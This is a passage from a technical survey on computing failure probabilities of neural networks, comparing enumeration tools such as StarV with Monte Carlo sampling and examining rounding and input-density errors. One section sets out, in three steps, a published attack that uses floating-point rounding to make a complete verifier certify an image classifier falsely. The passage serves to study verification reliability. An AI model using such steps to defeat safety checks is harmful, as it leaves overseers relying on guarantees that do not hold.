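A Dempster–Shafer structure describes such an input by assigning probabilities to intervals that may overlap, without specifying how the probability is spread within each interval. Suppose the intervals [0, 0.4], [0.3, 0.7] and [0.6, 1] have probabilities 0.3, 0.4 and 0.3. Then P(x ≤ 0.5) is at least 0.3, because the first interval lies entirely below 0.5. It is at most 0.7, because all of the second interval's probability might also lie below 0.5. These lower and upper bounds are called belief and plausibility.

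Goubault and Putot carry this description through a network by replacing the intervals with zonotopes, which are affine images of boxes. Like star sets, zonotopes record how neurons depend on the same inputs. Goubault and Putot report guaranteed results and a better balance between narrow bounds and speed than related probabilistic methods on ACAS Xu and other benchmarks.

The dependence between inputs may be uncertain too. Two sensors that each fail with probability 0.1 fail together with probability 0.01 if they are independent. Without that assumption, the probability of both failing could be anything from 0 to 0.1. In *Propagation of interval belief structures and imprecise copulas for neural network verification*, Pifarre-Esquerda, Goubault and Putot (2026) derive bounds that hold for every dependence within given limits. They have not implemented the method yet, and the computation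 it requires grows exponentially with the number of neurons per layer. With five inputs and ten intervals for each, a first-layer neuron can have 100,000 intervals. A neuron in the next layer that adds up 50 such neurons could have 10²⁵⁰ intervals if we never merge them.

### Random sampling

As we saw, random sampling reaches a given absolute error with the same number of runs for any network. For rare failures, the relative error matters more. If the true probability is p, the share of n random inputs whose outputs land in the target set has standard deviation √(p(1 − p)/n). For small p, dividing by p gives a relative error of about 1/√(np). A relative error of ε therefore takes

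$$n\approx\frac{1}{p\,\varepsilon^2}$$

samples. This number depends on p but still not on the network, whose size affects only how long each run takes.

StarV computed a probability of about 9 × 10⁻⁶ that network 1-6 violates property 2. Estimating such a probability by sampling, with a standard error of 10 percent of its value, takes about 11 million samples, of which about 100 would be failures. Being 95 percent confident that the error is below 10 percent takes about 43 million samples. An ACAS Xu network needs about 13,000 multiplications per run, so a processor core that does ten billion per second would finish the 11 million runs in about 14 seconds, whereas StarV took 1,287 seconds on 16 cores.

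Sampling can also reveal mistakes in an exact calculation. The Monte Carlo run mentioned earlier for this query found four failures in ten million samples, but there should have been about 90 if StarV's figure were right. The 95 percent confidence interval for the failure probability runs from 1.1 × 10⁻⁷ to 1.0 × 10⁻⁶, so StarV's figure is almost certainly too high if both calculations used the same input distribution.

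A 95 percent confidence interval comes from a procedure that encloses the true value in at least 95 percent of repetitions, but we can't tell whether it did so in a particular run. Sound bounds always enclose the true value, as long as the program and its arithmetic are correct. This difference matters more with many queries. If we compute an interval with 99.9 percent confidence for each of the 45 ACAS Xu networks, the chance that at least one is wrong can be as high as 4.4 percent.

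ε-ProVe, by Marzari and colleagues, combines boxes with sampling. It uses random inputs to predict the range of outputs in a box and then estimates the total safe volume from below, with a chosen confidence. Boetius and colleagues compared its upper bounds on the failure rate, at 99.9 percent confidence, with PV's sound ones. PV had a narrower bound in less time for 13 of 36 networks. For network 4-9, though, ε-ProVe reached 0.73 percent in 20 seconds, while PV was still at 1.55 percent after a minute.

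Plain sampling would have been faster than either for this purpose. For network 4-3, PV needed an hour to narrow the failure rate to an interval of 0.63 percentage points. About 15,000 random runs give a 99.9 percent confidence interval of the same width in a fraction of a second, so PV's only advantage is that its interval is certain to contain the true rate.

### When enumeration is worth the time

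Sampling becomes expensive when failures are very rare. Suppose a run of the network takes time t, the network has N regions and each region takes time τ to find and integrate. Enumeration is then faster than sampling if

$$p<\frac{t}{\varepsilon^2 N\tau}.$$

For StarV's query on network 1-6, the time per set, τ, is about 0.055 seconds on a single core. If each sample takes t = 1.3 microseconds and the target relative error is 10 percent, enumerating the query's 376,352 sets is faster than sampling only if the probability p is below about 6 × 10⁻⁹. With 1,000 regions, the limit rises to about 2 × 10⁻⁶.

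Network 5-3 is below the limit. StarV's exact method gave a failure probability of 1.8 × 10⁻⁹ in 419 seconds, on at most eight cores. Sampling would need about 56 billion runs, or 20 hours on one core. Importance sampling can reduce the number of runs by drawing more inputs near known failures and giving them less weight. But if it misses a separate group of failures, the estimate will be too low and its apparent error may still be small.

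Sampling cannot prove that the failure probability p is zero. If n runs produce no failure, p is below about 3/n with 95 percent confidence, so even a billion runs without a failure only give a limit of about 3 × 10⁻⁹. Branch and bound can prove that p is zero on a bounded input set, and it may finish quickly if all the outputs are far from the unsafe set.

Enumeration is the better choice when the answer lies very close to a required threshold. If a hiring network has a fairness ratio of 0.8001 and the law requires at least 0.8, branch and bound must bring its lower bound within 0.0001 of the true ratio, which may take longer than visiting every region. Sampling would need hundreds of millions of runs or more and still leave a small chance of the wrong verdict.

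## In what sense is the computed probability exact?

The region sum is an exact formula for P(f(X) ∈ S), but a program that evaluates it can still return a wrong number if it misses a region, counts one twice or gets an integral wrong. Even a correct result may differ from the deployed network's output probability, because rounding makes the network differ slightly from the function f and real inputs may not follow the density p.

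| Source of error | Remedy | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| lost or doubled regions | exact fractions | numbers hundreds of bits long and slow linear programs |
| integrals of a polynomial density | exact fractions | very long results in high dimensions |
| integrals of a Gaussian density | interval arithmetic, which gives bounds | many small boxes per region |
| rounding in the deployed network | a bound on the rounding error, or integer arithmetic | a range instead of one number, or a different network |
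| wrong input density | better data on the inputs | no arithmetic can help |

### Lost and misassigned regions

Linear-programming software accepts points that slightly violate an inequality, often by up to 10⁻⁶. The resulting error in the probability depends on how the program handles these points. Take f = ReLU(x₁ − x₂) + ReLU(x₁ + x₂ − 1) on the unit square. If the program treats the first neuron as off whenever x₁ − x₂ is at most 10⁻⁶, it assigns a strip of area 10⁻⁶ to the wrong activation pattern. Because f is continuous, the wrong formula is off by at most 10⁻⁶ on that strip, and P(f ≤ 1/2) changes by only 2.5 × 10⁻¹³. If the program instead discards the strip as empty, the probability falls by 7.5 × 10⁻⁷.

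The input probabilities of all the regions should sum to 1, so a sum well below 1 shows that regions with substantial probability were missed. This error can go undetected if another region is counted twice and makes up the difference.

Exact fractions prevent both mistakes. Every stored weight is already a fraction, since a single-precision number is a 24-bit integer times a power of two. In an ACAS Xu network, an input passes through seven weight matrices, so the entries of the final affine map need about 170 bits or more. With five inputs, finding a vertex means solving five equations, which can make the numbers about five times longer. By comparison, double precision has 53 bits, and processors handle it directly in hardware. Jia and Rinard note in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2020) that exact or conservative mixed-integer solvers exist, but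 that they perform poorly and nobody had applied them to neural networks.

Interval arithmetic takes less computation. The program stores a lower and an upper limit for every number and rounds them outwards. If the limits for a neuron's largest pre-activation lie on either side of zero, they don't determine whether the neuron splits the region. The program can then count the doubtful piece only in the upper bound on the probability.

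### Gaussian integrals

Fractions don't help with a Gaussian density, because the values of the normal distribution function Φ are generally irrational. The integrals also usually need Monte Carlo methods, as Cao and Katzfuss (2023) point out in *Linear-Cost Vecchia Approximation of Multivariate Normal Probabilities*. We can get guaranteed bounds by covering each polytope with boxes and rounding every value of Φ outwards, but slanted sides require many boxes.

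StarV's "exact" mode is exact only in the sense that it visits every set. Tran describes the distribution in his definition of a ProbStar in almost the same words as the title of Botev's paper, which suggests, but doesn't prove, that StarV uses Botev's estimator. Boetius and colleagues distinguish sound methods from probably sound ones, whose proofs are valid with a probability chosen in advance. A sum of estimated integrals without an error bound is neither sound nor probably sound.

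Even a published range may be too narrow. In Tran's cruise control example, the ranges for 20 and 30 time steps are 0.00005 and 0.0004 wide, which is far too narrow to explain the suspicious fall in the probability from 0.019 to 0.012.

### StarV's disagreement with Monte Carlo

The clearest warning is StarV's result for property 2 on network 1-6. Tran and colleagues found four failures in their Monte Carlo run, whereas 91 would be expected if StarV's figure were right. The chance of seeing four or fewer would then be about 10⁻³³.

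StarV and Monte Carlo seem to define the probability differently, but this does not explain the gap between their results. For property 3 on network 1-7, where every input in the box is a violation, StarV returns the box's probability of 0.9866, but Monte Carlo returns 1. The Monte Carlo samples therefore probably come only from inside the box. Dividing StarV's figure by the box's probability to match raises the expected number of failures from 91 to 92, which slightly widens the gap. If some samples did come from outside the box, they could only add failures.

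Errors in the integrals could have caused the gap. StarV adds up the unsafe parts of 80,621 sets, and an average overestimate of 1.1 × 10⁻¹⁰ per set would explain the whole gap. Random errors that average to zero would mostly cancel, so the errors would have to be biased upwards or include a few very large ones. The sets can also have many more constraints than input dimensions, of which there are five, and this violates an assumption of Botev's method.

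However, the number of sets can't be the only problem. With filtering, StarV adds up only 2,662 unsafe parts, and its lower bound of 3.88 × 10⁻⁶ still predicts 39 failures.

StarV's integrals are accurate in easier cases. For property 4 on network 1-9, it returns 0.989244, which matches the correct probability for a box with four random inputs, (2Φ(3) − 1)⁴, to six decimal places. But StarV found only 471 sets there, with an average probability of 0.002, so the match is little evidence of its accuracy on sets with a probability near 10⁻¹⁰.

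The other possible cause is that the two calculations used different input distributions. The probability of a rare failure is very sensitive to the input distribution. Suppose the failures lie three standard deviations from the mean in three of the inputs. If the sampling program used standard deviations that were 10 percent too small, the density there would fall by a factor of 17, which would account for most of the observed factor of 23.

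Results from Li and colleagues add another contradiction. They ran ProbStars with filtering on the same query and got a failure probability of at least 0.0028, about 300 times StarV's exact figure. With their own method, they proved that inputs with a total probability of 0.9847 are safe. These two numbers add up to 0.9875, more than the box's total probability of 0.9866. If both methods cover only the box, as their other results suggest, at least one of the two numbers is wrong. An overestimate by ProbStars, a misprint or a difference in the inputs would each explain this.

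(Li and colleagues also describe an output as unsafe when "clear of conflict" has the lowest score, whereas the original property forbids the highest. This is probably a slip in the text, because their ProbStar bounds for several other networks match the earlier experiments.)

None of these papers explains the discrepancies. One way to find the cause would be to take the sets with the largest computed unsafe probabilities, sample many points in a small box around each unsafe part, and compare the resulting estimates with StarV's integrals.

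### Estimates outside proved bounds

Kofnov and colleagues compared their cdf bounds with two estimates. One came from 100 million Monte Carlo samples, and the other from PLT, the grid method of Krapf and colleagues. They counted the thresholds at which each estimate fell outside the bounds. These are averages over the test cases in some of the groups:

| Data set | Noisy features | Distance between bounds | Thresholds | Monte Carlo outside | PLT outside |
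|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 1 | 0.013 | 20 | 7 | 18 |
| Iris, 25% uncertain | 1 | 0.010 | 8,000 | 1,093 | 1,604 |
| Wine, 25% uncertain | 3 | 0.00008 | 8,000 | 1,324 | 2,516 |
| Wine, 50% uncertain | 3 | 0.066 | 8,000 | 550 | 797 |

These counts may arise because the distance between the bounds varies along the curve. Where the cdf is flat, few inputs produce outputs near the threshold, so the bounds can be extremely close together, even though most of the average distances are far larger than the standard error of 100 million samples, which is at most 0.00005.

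Suppose the true cdf is 0.001 along a flat stretch and the bounds are 10⁻⁶ apart, with the true value in the middle. The Monte Carlo estimate has a standard error of 3.2 × 10⁻⁶, so the estimate falls outside the bounds 87 percent of the time. Almost no samples produce outputs within the stretch, so the estimate hardly changes along it. If the stretch contains 1,000 thresholds, a single error of a few millionths counts as 1,000 misses.

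Kofnov and colleagues give the same basic explanation and add that poor estimates can stay within wide bounds, so a low count may mean only that the bounds were loose. PLT also has binning error. Its average count is higher than Monte Carlo's in all 12 groups with results, though its median is lower in three of them.

The table doesn't give the size of the misses, so we can't tell whether either estimate is inaccurate enough to matter. An error of 0.00005 is harmless in an acceptance rate. A miss of 0.01 would be 200 standard errors, too large for sampling noise to explain.

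A large miss could also occur with correct bounds if the Monte Carlo samples included inputs that the bounds don't cover. The bounds are guaranteed only for inputs inside a chosen box, but a Gaussian extends beyond any such box. For one noisy feature, a box that ends three standard deviations from the mean leaves out 0.0027 of the probability, 54 times the largest standard error. Counting misses also assumes the bounds are correct, so it can't reveal an error in the program that computed them.

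### The network that actually runs

Even a perfect region sum describes a network that calculates with real numbers. Consider

$$f(x)=\mathrm{ReLU}(x+10^{17})-10^{17}$$

with x uniform between 0 and 1. In real arithmetic f(x) = x, so P(f > 1/2) is 1/2. Double-precision numbers near 10¹⁷ are 16 apart, so the computer rounds x + 10¹⁷ back to 10¹⁷ and the output is always 0. For the program that actually runs, the probability is 0.

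Trained networks rarely have such weights, but Jia and Rinard show that rounding can make a complete verifier wrong about ordinary ones too. A complete verifier is supposed to either prove a property or find a counterexample. They used MIPVerify, which turns the question into a mixed-integer optimisation problem, on image classifiers trained to resist small changes to the input. The attack works as follows:

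1. Darken an image until the verifier can only just prove that no allowed change alters its class. A further change in brightness of less than 10⁻⁷ would make the proof fail.
2. Ask the verifier for the allowed image that comes closest to changing class.
3. Make random changes of about 2 × 10⁻⁷ to that image until rounding errors in the deployed network change the class.

The final image is within the allowed limits, so it shows that the verifier's result is wrong. The last step works because the computed output fluctuates irregularly when a pixel changes by less than a millionth. This happens even when every neuron keeps its state, so the computed function isn't quite affine within a single activation region. The errors also depend on the software: Jia and Rinard tested five ways of computing the convolutional layers on processors and graphics cards, and had to find separate counterexamples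 for each. Zombori and colleagues also attack a verifier of this type in *Fooling a Complete Neural Network Verifier*.

Counterexamples this close to a boundary hardly affect a probability, because a random input seldom lands there. If rounding changes the output by at most η, the probability that the running network's output is at most y lies between F(y − η) and F(y + η), where F is the exact cdf. In the unit-square example with η = 10⁻⁶, P(f ≤ 1/2) changes by at most about 7.5 × 10⁻⁷. The range is much wider if the output has a point mass at y.

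An attacker who can choose the weights is more dangerous, since Jia and Rinard construct networks for which rounding errors make CROWN give wrong results. The branch-and-bound method of Boetius and colleagues and the hulls of Li and colleagues rely on bounds like CROWN's. Boetius and colleagues write that their bounds hold with absolute certainty. This is true of the algorithm in real arithmetic, but for a program to give the same guarantee, it must also round outwards and account for rounding in the deployed network.

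Some verifiers already track rounding errors for layers that compute plain sums of products. Jia and Rinard think the same approach should extend to faster convolution methods, but how well it would work is unknown. They also suggest quantised networks, which store numbers with few bits and can avoid floating-point arithmetic. The region sum for the original network then needs a bound on the effect of quantisation, which can serve as η. *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks* compares three ways to compute such bounds on ten ACAS Xu networks, with three bit widths and five sizes of input set. All three gave valid results in all 150 experiments.

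With few inputs, we can instead round the inputs to a grid before they enter the network and run the actual program on every grid point. Jia and Rinard use this method to answer yes-or-no questions in a later paper, *Verifying Low-Dimensional Input Neural Networks via Input Quantization*. To get a probability, we add up the probabilities of the grid cells whose outputs are in S. With 100 values for each of five inputs, this takes ten billion runs, or about 3.6 hours on one core at 1.3 microseconds per run. The result accounts for every rounding error in the network, but it applies only to a network that rounds its inputs this coarsely.

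### The input density

The density p is often an assumption. Kofnov and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the diabetes data because the measurements came without any, and they gave it the same standard deviation as the whole feature. Krapf and colleagues also used data sets with artificial uncertainty. Both choices are reasonable for comparing methods, but the resulting probabilities don't describe real measurement errors.

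If the true density is q, the error in any probability is at most half the integral of |p − q|. For a single Gaussian input whose standard deviation is 10 percent too large, this bound is about 0.05. An error of that size may be tolerable in an acceptance rate near one half, but it is thousands of times larger than the failure probability StarV reported for network 1-6.
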